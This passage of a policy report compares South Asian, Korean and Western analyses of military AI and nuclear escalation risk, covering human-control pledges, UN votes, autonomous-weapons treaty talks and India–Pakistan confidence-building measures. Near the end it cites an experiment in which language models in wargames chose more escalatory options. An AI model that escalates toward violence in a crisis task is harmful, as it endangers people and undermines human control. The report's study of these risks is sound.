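| "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | Warning and advice before the order, and the steps that carry it out |
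| "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems | UN General Assembly, December 2025 | The whole system, with or without AI |

Pakistan's support system almost certainly meets the first standard. It might fail the second if it filters the warnings that reach the prime minister and no officer checks the ones it leaves out. Nobody can apply the third until governments agree on what overseeing a whole system involves.

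Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad support for human control of nuclear decisions but no agreed list of the actions it covers. Each country understands the term in its own way. Some may mean a human in the loop, who must approve an action, and others a human on the loop, who watches the machine and can step in.

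Talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) have produced more detail on human control. A 2024 UN report summarised by Su and colleagues lists what an operator should be able to do: exercise judgement, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or switch off the weapon. The last requirement is hard to apply to nuclear forces because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. People have to exercise control over a nuclear missile before launch, during the warning and advice stages that the narrowest wording leaves out.

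The phrase also does not specify which human is in control. It could be a North Korean unit commander with delegated launch authority, or the captain of a submarine that has lost contact with its government. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reads the Chinese–US commitment as a safeguard against unauthorised people as well as machines. This stricter standard is useful for Korea, where South Korean analysts fear delegation at least as much as automation.

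Some governments without nuclear weapons object in principle to a promise of human control. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments worried in closed meetings that the promise might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States left the promise out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. The objection is fair as disarmament politics, but it isn't evidence that the promise would make an accident more likely.

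A more serious weakness is that the principle does not address automation bias. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss control function by function, separately from the talks on LAWS. For India and Pakistan, a statement that software is allowed to sort radar data but not to recommend a launch would be far more informative than another promise that a human decides.

### What governments have said and how they voted

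Pakistan is among the more vocal supporters of binding limits on lethal autonomous weapons systems. In May 2024 it submitted a working paper in Geneva proposing elements of a treaty, including restrictions on how such weapons operate and a national system to investigate violations. India takes part in the same talks but resists categorical bans. Sahar Khan says India prefers flexible, non-binding norms under existing humanitarian law, which would preserve its technological options.

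Their votes fit these positions. In December 2023 India joined Belarus, Mali and Russia in voting against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. A year later India abstained on the next one, and North Korea, which had abstained on the first, voted against it. Pakistan and South Korea supported both. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty. The campaign's headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to refer to the 2026 vote.

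South Korea has put more effort into summits on responsible military AI. It co-hosted the first in The Hague in 2023 and hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. The Seoul summit produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action, which calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Pakistan endorsed it, as SIPRI notes, while India and China did not. North Korea did not take part.

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean institute RSIS, lists North Korea among the opponents, along with France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

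These votes are a poor guide to which states might automate nuclear command. France and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution, although its preamble notes their promise of human control, which goes further than India's or China's. Pakistan abstained, although it had endorsed similar language in Seoul. It may have been reluctant to accept oversight of its whole command system, which is more than the Blueprint called for.

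In October 2025, Su and colleagues listed India and North Korea among the states with no clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons. India's position became clearer on 24 February 2026, when its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Ballawar, who previously worked with India's foreign ministry, says India abstained in December because it wants norms that apply equally to everyone, including nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India also worries that too much attention to risk could stigmatise technologies that developing countries need.

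The wording of the resolution only partly supports that explanation. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly directs its request to publish national policies at "nuclear-weapon States", a term that the Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves for five countries. On a strict reading, China therefore has more to do under the resolution than India or Pakistan. The term may still annoy the Indian and Pakistani governments because it excludes them from the recognised nuclear powers. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Assembly also put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

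North Korea also voted against a milder text, a general resolution on military AI that the Assembly approved in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. India, Pakistan and South Korea are not among the ten states that the United Nations lists as opposing it or abstaining. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first on military AI under UN auspices.

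China set out its own proposals for governing AI, cyberspace and outer space in an arms control white paper on 27 November 2025. It was the first such paper with a chapter on these fields, and Jiang takes it as a sign that Beijing will be more active on them.

### A ban on autonomous weapons

Yanitra Kumaraguru, the Sri Lankan law lecturer in Topychkanov's volume, wants a treaty that bans the development, production and use of LAWS before countries field them widely. She argues that a machine cannot grasp the value of the life it takes, and that it would struggle to tell fighters from civilians, as the law requires, when, for example, a child picks up a weapon lying beside a road. If the machine kills the child, it is also unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the officer who deployed it is responsible.

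Nishida Michiru, a Japanese contributor to Saalman's East Asian volume, offers two tests for proposals like this: whether states can define what they are limiting, and whether they can verify that others comply. A third test is whether the governments concerned would agree to the proposal.

Kumaraguru's definition of human control is stricter than most. The operator has to understand the situation, have enough information and time to make a legal and ethical judgement, and be able to intervene immediately before the weapon uses force. Merely approving the machine's suggestion does not count. This deals with automation bias directly but creates a problem for air defence, because few officers could meet the standard in the 30 to 45 seconds that Pakistan reportedly had to assess the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan. A treaty could exempt weapons that shoot only at missiles, but many missile-defence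 batteries can also shoot down crewed aircraft.

Verification is harder still, because an inspector can count drones but can't tell from the outside whether they need a person's approval to fire, and a software update could change that after the inspection. Topychkanov suggests that states could announce deployments in advance and keep LAWS to agreed locations. This would help along a disputed border, where a neighbour may take a new robotic sentry as preparation for an attack, but it would leave the software unchecked. Topychkanov adds that a ban might start without verification, like the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, however, so the precedent would do little to reassure a country that fears its neighbour will cheat.

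Kumaraguru cites as a precedent the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before anyone had used such weapons widely. The protocol is narrower than she needs, because the parties promised not to use or transfer the lasers but did not ban research or production. Topychkanov finds no case in nuclear arms control where states limited a technology that was still in development.

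He also thinks a ban on research and production would appeal to neither India nor Pakistan. Pakistan's support for a treaty doesn't necessarily contradict this. A country that trails its rival in military AI stands to gain a good deal from limits on both, and as long as India opposes a ban, Pakistan can propose one with little risk to its own programmes.

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one government can block a decision. Kumaraguru anticipated this obstacle, writing in 2020 that supporters might have to pursue the treaty in another forum. The convention's review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the strongest resistance came from the United States and Russia. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the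 International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

Even a successful treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons would leave out most of what Pakistani analysts fear. Neither a satellite that finds a missile launcher nor the software that searches its images is a lethal weapon. If an Indian officer then orders a missile strike on that launcher, a human has made the decision. South Korea's Kill Chain would also remain legal as long as a person gave the order. The ban would do more to prevent drones from starting a fight by mistake.

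### Keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles

A narrower ban would cover only unmanned vehicles with nuclear weapons. Jiang proposes that China and the United States start by keeping them out of disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait, then invite other countries to join, and eventually discuss a treaty on autonomous vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues recommend a similar ban that also covers dual-capable vehicles, so that nobody could evade it by calling a weapon conventional.

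The ban needs a careful definition, because every ballistic missile is unmanned and flies itself after launch. A workable definition would cover drones and underwater vehicles that can patrol for hours or change course to look for a target. Including dual-capable vehicles would make the ban harder to evade but much wider. Neither India nor Pakistan could easily prove that a large attack drone was unable to carry a nuclear warhead.

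Still, this is the most realistic of the bans. India and Pakistan have not announced such a weapon, so neither would have to scrap one. North Korea, however, says it has tested a nuclear underwater drone, and it would be very unlikely to give it up in return for a promise from others not to build one. The ban would also address Topychkanov's worry about dual-capable autonomous weapons.

### What India and Pakistan have already agreed

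India and Pakistan have reached three nuclear agreements despite their hostility. Their foreign ministries promised two of them in a memorandum at Lahore in February 1999, but did not sign them until 2005 and 2007.

| Signed | What each side promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and to exchange lists of them every January | Air bases and mobile launchers |
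| 2005 | To give at least three days' notice of a ballistic missile test | Cruise missiles, drones and anything fired in combat |
| 2007 | To tell the other at once about a nuclear weapons accident that could cause fallout or nuclear war | Accidents with weapons the owner calls conventional |

The 2025 crisis strained the 1988 agreement. Two weeks before the fighting, Pakistan said it might suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. India then struck air bases, and an explosion was reported near the storage site in the Kirana Hills. The agreement protects installations such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the air bases do not obviously qualify. Whether a warhead store qualifies is debatable, and both countries' lists of installations are secret. The two governments exchanged their lists again on 1 January 2026, as they have every year since 1992. The agreement therefore survived,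 and there is no public evidence that either side broke it.

The fighting provided much less evidence about the other two agreements. The 2005 agreement covers missile tests, not missiles fired in combat, and neither country reported an accident of the kind the 2007 agreement covers. The 2007 agreement runs for five years at a time, and it is unclear whether the two governments renewed it after 2022. Its limits were already apparent in March 2022, when India took two days to publicly acknowledge its stray BrahMos missile. India classes the missile as conventional, so by its own reading it had no duty to report the incident.

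The agreements have lasted partly because none of them requires inspections, limits a weapon or makes a government reveal how its command system works. Modest additions on AI could build on these texts, which both governments already accept. The 1988 agreement bans "any action" aimed at damaging a nuclear installation, and the governments could declare that this includes a cyberattack. They could also extend the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles and dual-capable drones, and state that the 2007 agreement covers a serious failure of warning software.

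Diplomatic support for such measures also continued after the fighting. Geo News' *Pakistan's arms-control agenda advances as UN body adopts four resolutions* reports that two Pakistani resolutions, on regional disarmament and confidence-building, passed by consensus a few months later. India did not force a vote on either, though general resolutions like these do not commit it to anything specific.

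### Risk-reduction centres and rules at sea

Malinda Meegoda, the other Sri Lankan contributor to Topychkanov's volume, wants China, India and Pakistan to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres like those of the United States and Russia. These permanently staffed offices exchange notices of missile tests and similar events, and the US centre began handling cybersecurity risks in 2013. A centre would have helped Pakistan check the hoax call of 2008.

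The proposed centres are easy to define and need little verification, because their staff only send and receive messages. The political obstacle is China, which has avoided nuclear talks with India. India and Pakistan could start without China. But they would have to use the centres during crises as well as in calm periods, and their military hotline failed in the crisis of 2001–02. It worked better in 2025, when the two countries' military operations chiefs arranged the ceasefire of 10 May by telephone.

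Meegoda also recommends an agreement modelled on the Soviet–US Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for warships and aircraft that met at close quarters. He expects the region's navies to exercise with swarms of underwater vehicles, which could cause an unintended clash. The 1972 text would need rewriting to cover these vehicles, because it defines a warship as a vessel with a commissioned officer in command and a crew on board, and it covers only manned aircraft.

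Secrecy also complicates rules for underwater vehicles. Surface ships can see and signal each other, but a navy won't disclose where its submarines are or where its drones are searching for the other side's. Sudarshan Shrikhande, in a brief summarised in APLN's *Policy Briefs*, doubts that formal measures matter most at sea and puts more weight on leaders' strategic judgement. A limited agreement could still help, for instance by requiring uncrewed surface vessels to carry markings and keep a set distance from warships, since each side could see whether the other complied.

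Meegoda wants such measures to be legally binding because India and Pakistan can too easily neglect political promises. He concedes that even good measures could collapse suddenly without progress on the border disputes. The 1988 agreement partly answers this concern, since it has survived several crises while the disputes remained unsettled.

Topychkanov mentions cooperative flights over each other's territory, like those under the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, as another way to prevent misunderstandings. AI makes this idea less attractive, because regular, high-quality pictures of Pakistani garrisons would be excellent training data for software that looks for launchers. Flights meant to reassure Pakistan could therefore make its forces easier to find, a risk that notices and telephone calls don't carry.

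### Sahar Khan's narrow measures

Sahar Khan argues that India and Pakistan can reduce the dangers of AI without broad arms control. She proposes four steps, some of which would work much better than others.

The simplest remedy is for India and Pakistan to reaffirm publicly that they will not delegate the launch of nuclear weapons to a machine. India has already said almost this, and Pakistan came close to saying it in Seoul. Nobody could verify such a statement, but it would be easy to make, and each government could hold the other to it.

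Her best proposal is a separate channel for drone incidents. When a drone crosses the border, officers would use the channel to establish quickly who sent it and to calm the situation. Existing hotlines are designed for incidents in which people work out who is responsible at human speed, while a future incident might involve a swarm or faked radar tracks. The channel's scope is easy to define, and it would help even when one side doubts the other's answer, because a denial can later be checked against the wreckage. It would work less well for drones that militants fly, since a government may not know about them or may not admit that it does.

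Khan also wants each military to adopt a "pause-and-verify" rule for automated air defences. During an unclear alert, the system would need a second confirmation before it could attack a wider set of targets. If two independent sensors are each as accurate as the warning system in the earlier worked example, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms from 1 in 100 checks to 1 in 10,000, but raises the share of real attacks missed from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. That trade-off makes sense before widening a war, but not when a missile is seconds from an air base. Khan's rule applies only to attacks on a wider set of targets, so a battery could still defend itself. Neither country could see whether the other followed the rule, but each would benefit from following it even if the other did not.

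The weakest step is an informal understanding not to launch cyber operations against systems close to nuclear command. Each side would have to tell the other which networks to avoid, and an attacker could use that list to find targets. The lists under the 1988 agreement pose less of a problem because reactors are hard to hide. Jiang's proposal that China and the United States spare each other's nuclear command systems has the same problem, and he says the two countries would need to work out how to distinguish networks that serve both military and civilian purposes. A promise to refrain only from sabotage would be easier to accept but almost impossible to check, because an intruder who only wants to listen looks much like one who wants to do damage.

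### Steps that need no agreement with a rival

India could review its own nuclear systems without agreement from Pakistan or China. In another brief that APLN lists, Sanjay Mahindru examines whether India needs a Nuclear Risk Reduction Review and what form it might take. The United States set up a comparable "fail-safe" review in 2022. Su and colleagues recommend that any such review look at failures of AI models and threats to information security.

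India already has some of the process for such a review. Its 2003 statement on its nuclear command says that the cabinet committee on security reviewed the command structure, the readiness of the forces, the targeting strategy and the procedures for alert and launch. The value of a new review would depend on who carried it out. Officers who inspect a system they also run may overlook problems they have already missed. An independent team with the right clearances could check whether a tool that an army unit built for itself feeds information into nuclear decisions. Pakistan would learn little from a secret review, but it would still be safer if the review made India's system safer.

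The same logic applies to Arie Koichi's proposal that the United States consult Japan and South Korea about AI in its nuclear forces. The allies would not have to define AI precisely or inspect anybody's weapons, and North Korea could not block the talks. South Korea already has a suitable forum in the Nuclear Consultative Group, which it set up with the United States in 2023. The United States will probably not describe its command software in detail, but it could tell its allies which tasks it reserves for people and how it tests the systems that do the rest. Consultation should reassure South Korea about the US nuclear umbrella, but it would not reassure North Korea and might worry it if the talks turned to how AI could help find North Korean missiles.

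Seoul's statements on human control have a similar gap. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so a pledge about nuclear decisions does not constrain it. The decision that could start a nuclear war on the peninsula may be a South Korean order to strike North Korean missiles with conventional ones. Choi's proposal for safeguards in the allies' combined command system comes closer to addressing this risk. Those safeguards could include a rule requiring confirmation from a separate source before any pre-emptive strike based on a software-generated warning.

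Measures that involve North Korea are much less likely to succeed. Its votes against even general texts on military AI suggest that it won't accept technical talks soon, and the 2018 military accord, the obvious framework for them, has collapsed. APLN lists a proposal by Frank O'Donnell for the United States, South Korea and China to coordinate their diplomacy and pursue "stable co-existence" on the peninsula. The three would find it hard to agree on what that phrase means, because coexisting with a nuclear-armed North conflicts with the aim of disarming it. Including China makes sense because North Korea has more reason to listen to it than to South Korea. Until such talks begin, a working military telephone line between the two Koreas would probably do more good than any agreement on AI.

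### Why Sri Lankans look to law and the nuclear rivals to dialogue

In Topychkanov's volume, the calls for legal limits come from the two Sri Lankan contributors. Sial and two Russians, Topychkanov and Dmitry Stefanovich, recommend a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine and modernisation that would include AI. Later Indian writing also tends to favour transparency and confidence-building.

This is partly because Kumaraguru is a lawyer and campaigner, while most of the Indian and Pakistani authors work on defence. Their countries' positions explain more. Sri Lanka has no nuclear weapons and no military AI programme that a treaty would restrict. It could do little to stop a war between its neighbours but might suffer from the fallout, so rules that bind the stronger states are the main protection available to it.

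An Indian or Pakistani analyst considering a ban has to ask what happens if the other side cheats. Dialogue does not require either government to give up weapons, and it lets each find out what the other is building before promising anything. However, dialogue is also easier to do badly than a ban. China, India and Pakistan have held many unofficial meetings, and China and India held their ninth annual defence dialogue in 2019, but Topychkanov reports that the participants continued to avoid discussing nuclear weapons and emerging technology.

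The division between law and dialogue is less clear among governments. Pakistan officially wants a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems, though Sial does not ask for one in her chapter, and India and Pakistan have kept a binding agreement on nuclear installations through every crisis since 1991. They seem willing to accept legal obligations when the text is short, the duties are equal and compliance reveals almost nothing. Advance notice of cruise missile tests would meet all three conditions, while a ban on all autonomous weapons meets only the condition of equal duties.

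## How regional assessments differ from US and European analysis

South Asian and Korean analysts describe mostly the same dangers as US and European ones but rank them differently. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a Western paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for SIPRI, deals with AI outside nuclear command, which is also what worries Sial in Pakistan and Choi in South Korea.

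| Point | Sial (Pakistan, 2020) | Sethi (India, 2026) | Choi (South Korea, 2026) | Chernavskikh and Palayer (SIPRI, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | India finds and destroys hidden weapons | Leaders rely on what software has already interpreted | North Korea fires early for fear of losing its arsenal | Leaders trust opaque advice and act too fast |
| Adversary in view | India | No particular rival | North Korea, provoked by the South's own forces | Mostly the United States, Russia and China |
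| Conventional forces | Central | One route among several | Central | Central |
| Machines or people | AI may help with warning; politicians decide on launch | Doubts that a machine could manage a crisis | Fast software is risky, but AI monitoring could calm a crisis | Machines cannot doubt, so people must |
| Remedy | Regional dialogue on doctrine | Limits on AI that advises leaders | Safeguards in the allied command; a line to Pyongyang | Training, cross-checks, several human approvals, hotlines |

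Sethi's column is closer to SIPRI's than to Sial's, so the table does not divide neatly into a regional view and a Western one.

Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish deliberate escalation, which a state intends, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. They also list accidents and unauthorised acts. Sial mainly fears a deliberate Indian attack. Choi's scenario combines both kinds of escalation, because North Korea would fire on purpose, but out of a fear that Seoul had not meant to cause.

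The choice of adversary is clearest in the examples. Chernavskikh and Palayer say that small arsenals such as India's, Pakistan's and North Korea's may become more vulnerable, but they illustrate this with China's worries about the United States. When they compare how leaders authorise a launch, they classify France, Russia, the United States and China but leave out India, which published its arrangements in 2003. The paper does not mention South Korea.

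Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen next and software that recommends an action. They argue that even descriptive software can push a leader towards escalation through its layout or wording. This is a problem for Patil and Rawat's rule of "suggestion, not action", because a display can mislead without suggesting anything. They also think AI is better at predicting where a missile will land than at judging whether an enemy means to attack.

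Saalman reports more confidence in machines among East Asian experts, whom she does not name in that passage. They saw an advantage in decisions based on objective criteria and free of human error. This confidence may be held mostly by Chinese experts, since neither Hwang Ji-Hwan nor Su Fei makes the argument in their chapters on Korea, and Saalman found that Chinese technical papers hardly discuss keeping a human in the loop.

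A military can carry out most of SIPRI's remedies alone, with its own software and staff, while Sial wants the rivals to talk to each other. SIPRI's call for several human approvals also suits countries with more time to decide. If each approval took a minute, three would use up almost a third of a ten-minute missile flight.

Speakers at CISS's Islamabad conference wanted new rules on emerging technology to avoid marginalising developing countries, a demand missing from the SIPRI paper. Some warned that export controls might widen the technological gap. India has a similar worry about stigmatising technologies that poorer countries need, so on this point India and Pakistan agree with each other more than with Western analysts.

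### False positives and false negatives

Besides a false alarm, or false positive, a warning system can produce a false negative, which is a real attack that it misses.

Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books on AI and autonomy. She concludes that Chinese analysts worry much more about false negatives, above all failing to detect a fast, stealthy US precision strike. US analysts, she says, are often preoccupied with false positives. She finds similar concerns to China's in Russia. A Chinese expert at the Beijing workshop feared that US advances would turn China's second strike into a "third strike", meaning China might suffer successive attacks and never get to retaliate.

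With a given sensor, a country can reduce false alarms only by accepting a higher risk of missing a real missile, and vice versa. Suppose software gives every radar track a danger score. The scores for harmless tracks and real missiles each form a bell curve, and the missile curve is centred three standard deviations higher. Operators have to choose the score that sets off the alarm. Because the curves overlap, raising that score reduces false alarms but misses more missiles.

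| Setting | Harmless tracks that cause an alarm | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only at a high score | 1% | 25% |
| Balanced | 7% | 7% |
| Alarm at a low score | 25% | 1% |
| Better software (curves four standard deviations apart), balanced | 2% | 2% |

A government that mostly fears missing an attack will set a low threshold for raising an alarm and get many false alarms. Saalman warns that in China, the fear of missing an attack could similarly lead to more automation in command systems, and so to a false alarm.

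The right choice depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *F* be the harm from launching on a false alarm and *M* the extra harm from holding fire during a real attack. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, launching makes sense only when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If *F* is 100, *M* might be 1 for a country with plenty of hidden submarines, because it can retaliate later, and its leaders should be 99 per cent sure before they fire. For a country that would lose most of its arsenal by waiting, *M* might be 50, and the threshold falls to 67 per cent. Making weapons harder to destroy is therefore a better way to reduce the fear of losing them than making alarms more sensitive, because it lowers *M* without adding false alarms.

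Saalman's evidence is strongest for China, though she does not say how many of the 904 texts express the fear of missing an attack. She gives no similar count for US writing, and for Russia she cites only a 2006 policy memo. The US government also takes missed attacks seriously. Chernavskikh and Palayer list the United States and Russia as countries that keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, which protects against losing them on the ground. US analysts may write more about false alarms because their government has already guarded against a missed attack.

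Pakistani texts are divided. Sial's chapter fits the Chinese pattern: she wants better early warning because Pakistan fears a pre-emptive Indian strike, and she does not discuss false alarms. Abdul Moiz Khan discusses launch-on-warning because of the same fear. Sahar Khan, Nazir and Imtiaz, all writing in 2026, worry more about misread radar signals and mistaken targets. In the South Asian volume, Meegoda, a Sri Lankan, warns that "a single false positive" could end in catastrophe, and Roy, an Indian, also dwells on a false alarm. The fear of missed attacks therefore doesn't seem to be common to the whole region.

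South Korean analysts have reason to fear both missed attacks and false alarms. Under Kill Chain, the South could suffer a nuclear explosion in Seoul if it misses launch preparations, or start a war if it acts on a false alarm. Neither Hwang nor Su draws Saalman's contrast. Choi worries about software that misjudges and moves too fast, while Yang worries about a Northern attack that paralyses the South before it can respond. South Korean writers attribute the clearest fear of missing an attack to North Korea.

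### Is there a distinct regional view?

The idea most likely to be distinctive to the region is that AI in conventional forces matters more than AI in nuclear command, but Verbruggen, a European, gives one of the fullest statements of it in the South Asian volume. She focuses on the United States and its European allies, and begins with their nuclear forces. She expects AI to help steer new French, British and US missile submarines. The US B-21 bomber and a planned Franco-German combat aircraft could both fly without a crew, although the US and French governments have said that nuclear missions will have a crew for now.

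Verbruggen argues that AI's effect on stability goes far beyond nuclear weapons. Sial's case centers on better detection and precision, but Verbruggen includes other effects as well. She thinks that at some point only autonomous weapons may be fast enough to respond to other autonomous weapons, which would push every country to buy them. Logistics software drastically cut the time needed to deploy forces in the 1990–91 Gulf War, and faster deployment leaves less time for civilians to object. Unmanned vehicles can operate under the Arctic ice, near waters where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines. Leaders may also use cyber and electronic attacks more readily because nothing explodes, yet the victim may think its nuclear command is the target.

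Verbruggen undercuts Sial on air defence. She sees no sign that current AI will improve it enough to change strategic relations, and Indian interceptors are an important part of Sial's evidence. If Verbruggen is right, the Pakistani case has to rest more on surveillance and missiles.

The argument about hidden weapons also has Western origins. Verbruggen cites a 2017 article by the US-based scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued that new technology was making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Six months before Sial's chapter appeared, Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor to Saalman's volume, wrote that AI could help the United States learn the routes, launch sites and deployment rules of China's mobile missiles. Sial's argument closely resembles Li's, with India in place of the United States and Pakistan in place of China.

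Li and Sial both come from countries that rely on mobile missiles and face an opponent with better sensors. Roy lives in the same region as Sial but does not share that strategic position, and Li's chapter has more in common with Sial's than Roy's does. A US analyst, whose country has hundreds of warheads at sea, can accept all of Sial's reasoning and still consider automation bias the bigger problem at home.

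### Borrowed arguments and shared funders

Sial includes Pakistani scholars and the newspaper Dawn among her sources on Pakistan's command system and India's weapons, but for AI she relies almost entirely on authors at Western institutions. She cites the summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, for her statement that AI could greatly improve surveillance. For the claim that submarines may stop being the ultimate deterrent, she cites Verbruggen and Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Verbruggen cites the same page of Rickli's chapter when discussing the temptation to strike first.

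Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly comes from authors repeating one another's argument. None of the three had tested whether software can find a submarine or a mobile launcher.

Roy follows a similar pattern in her chapter, citing Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, after she compares the stock market's flash crash with a battlefield. Su Fei cites Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, who worked at the universities of Cambridge and Helsinki, when warning that hackers could compromise nuclear command and weaken the US umbrella. Rickli, Horowitz, Avin and Amadae all wrote for SIPRI's Euro-Atlantic volume, which Vincent Boulanin edited. The South Asian volume also takes its definition of AI from the Euro-Atlantic one.

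Western funders and institutions play a large part in this debate. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded both the project that published Sial and the 2025 SIPRI paper, which are on opposite sides of this comparison. Sial has held fellowships at the Stimson Center in Washington and at Sandia, another US nuclear weapons laboratory. Stimson also runs South Asian Voices, which has published much of the later Indian and Pakistani writing. Even at CISS's conference in Islamabad, only one of the four speakers in the session on military AI was Pakistani. The others were Rickli, Topychkanov and the Italian researcher Alice Saltini.

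Funders show little sign of dictating conclusions. Sial remained suspicious of India after her US fellowships, and Saalman criticises US nuclear policy in a US-funded volume. Funders are more likely to influence who gets published and in what terms. An analyst who writes fluent English and already knows words like "counterforce" and "strategic stability" is easier to invite to a workshop. Saalman's reading of Chinese sources suggests how much English-language work can miss. The technical papers she found had shifted towards offensive weapons, whether or not official doctrine reflected this.

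### What Western analysts missed or reached late

In June 2025 Chernavskikh and Palayer described the effect of non-nuclear military AI on nuclear escalation as "relatively underexplored". Sial and Verbruggen had both centred their chapters on it five years earlier, in a volume from the same institute. The 2025 paper cites the Euro-Atlantic volume several times but neither of the regional volumes. Only one of its 55 footnotes cites a work from an Indian, Pakistani or South Korean research institute. That work is a collection edited by Sethi, which the paper cites for a point about fallout.

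The same thing happened on a smaller scale with satellites. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of a cyberattack on a space system that supports both nuclear and conventional weapons, which leads the victim to respond as if its deterrent were under attack. Their sources for this example include SIPRI's final report on the project, which Boulanin and colleagues published in June 2020. Sial had already published her scenario of an Indian attack on a Pakistani military satellite in April 2020. US scholars had written about the general danger before her, but Sial applied it to a crisis between two specific countries.

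Some regional concerns are still missing from the 2025 paper:

- Militants do not appear in it. Meegoda warned in 2020 that one of their cyberattacks could pass for a state's, and in South Asia that is a likelier way for a crisis to begin than a failure of nuclear command software.
- The authors say that countries with a no-first-use policy, such as India, would take longer to launch and so reduce the risk. They discuss conventional attacks on nuclear forces in general, but don't mention that India's promise leaves Pakistan exposed to one.
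- Their examples of alliances are NATO and the union of Russia and Belarus. Neither resembles the Korean case, in which an ally without nuclear weapons plans its own strikes on a nuclear-armed neighbour's missiles.

Western work is ahead in other respects. Chernavskikh and Palayer explain that an attacker could steal an AI model and extract sensitive data from it, perhaps enough to locate important military sites. Sial does not consider this risk, though it matters a great deal to a country whose software tracks all its own launchers, as Pakistan's apparently does.

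They also have better wartime evidence. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerial attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. These cases show that conventional weapons with AI can damage nuclear forces, as Sial feared, and that the victim may threaten a nuclear response. Russia did not carry one out, but it has thousands of other warheads, so its restraint is weak evidence of what Pakistan or North Korea would do after losing a large part of a small arsenal.

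### Weak evidence on both sides

Experts' closeness to government is a problem in both Pakistan and Europe, but it is more serious in Pakistan. Pakistan's most senior military officer gave the keynote at CISS's conference, one of his predecessors had a session to himself, and an adviser from the Strategic Plans Division spoke on arms control. Two UN disarmament officials and the deputy research director of Sweden's defence research agency contributed to Boulanin's volume. The bigger difference is that Western authors such as Saalman criticise their own governments' nuclear policy more readily.

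A lack of technical training does not fully explain the thin technical evidence in the regional work. Roy has an engineering degree, and Kulshrestha studied physics and spent decades in naval weapons inspection, but they lack access to test results. Boulanin's volume at least opens with three chapters on how AI and autonomous systems work, including one from an engineer's perspective.

An Indian team, Patil and Rawat, and a European team, Chernavskikh and Palayer, have both read too much into a 2024 experiment on language models by Rivera and colleagues. The experiment had no human participants, yet Chernavskikh and Palayer say the models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did.

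Both sides also use Cold War analogies. Roy, Meegoda, and Chernavskikh and Palayer all use the Petrov case to show the value of human judgement. The case is a good argument against false positives, but it doesn't help with false negatives, since an officer who distrusted the computer during a real attack would have been wrong. Experts outside the West can also focus on the great powers. Saalman noticed that Japanese experts at SIPRI's workshops concentrated on China, Russia and the United States and said less about Japan's own military AI.

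No known survey or wargame compares regional and Western experts on AI and nuclear risk. The closest thing to a systematic comparison is Saalman's reading of Chinese texts, which covers neither South Asia nor Korea. Saalman concluded from the crisis scenarios at the Beijing workshop that pre-emption is more likely in other domains, such as cyberspace, than with nuclear weapons. A US participant complained that existing exercises follow too neat a sequence of events, whereas a real crisis involves several incidents and many actors at once.

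Saalman ended her volume by proposing a matrix comparing East Asian countries' geography, alliances, strategic culture and perceived threats. An experiment could go further by giving retired officers from Pakistan, India, South Korea and the United States the same ambiguous radar warning, after telling half of each group that they command a large hidden arsenal and the other half that they command a small exposed one. If their answers varied mainly with the arsenal, the supposed regional view would be one that officers of any nationality might take from a position of weakness. History and strategic culture would explain more of the difference if the answers varied mainly with nationality.
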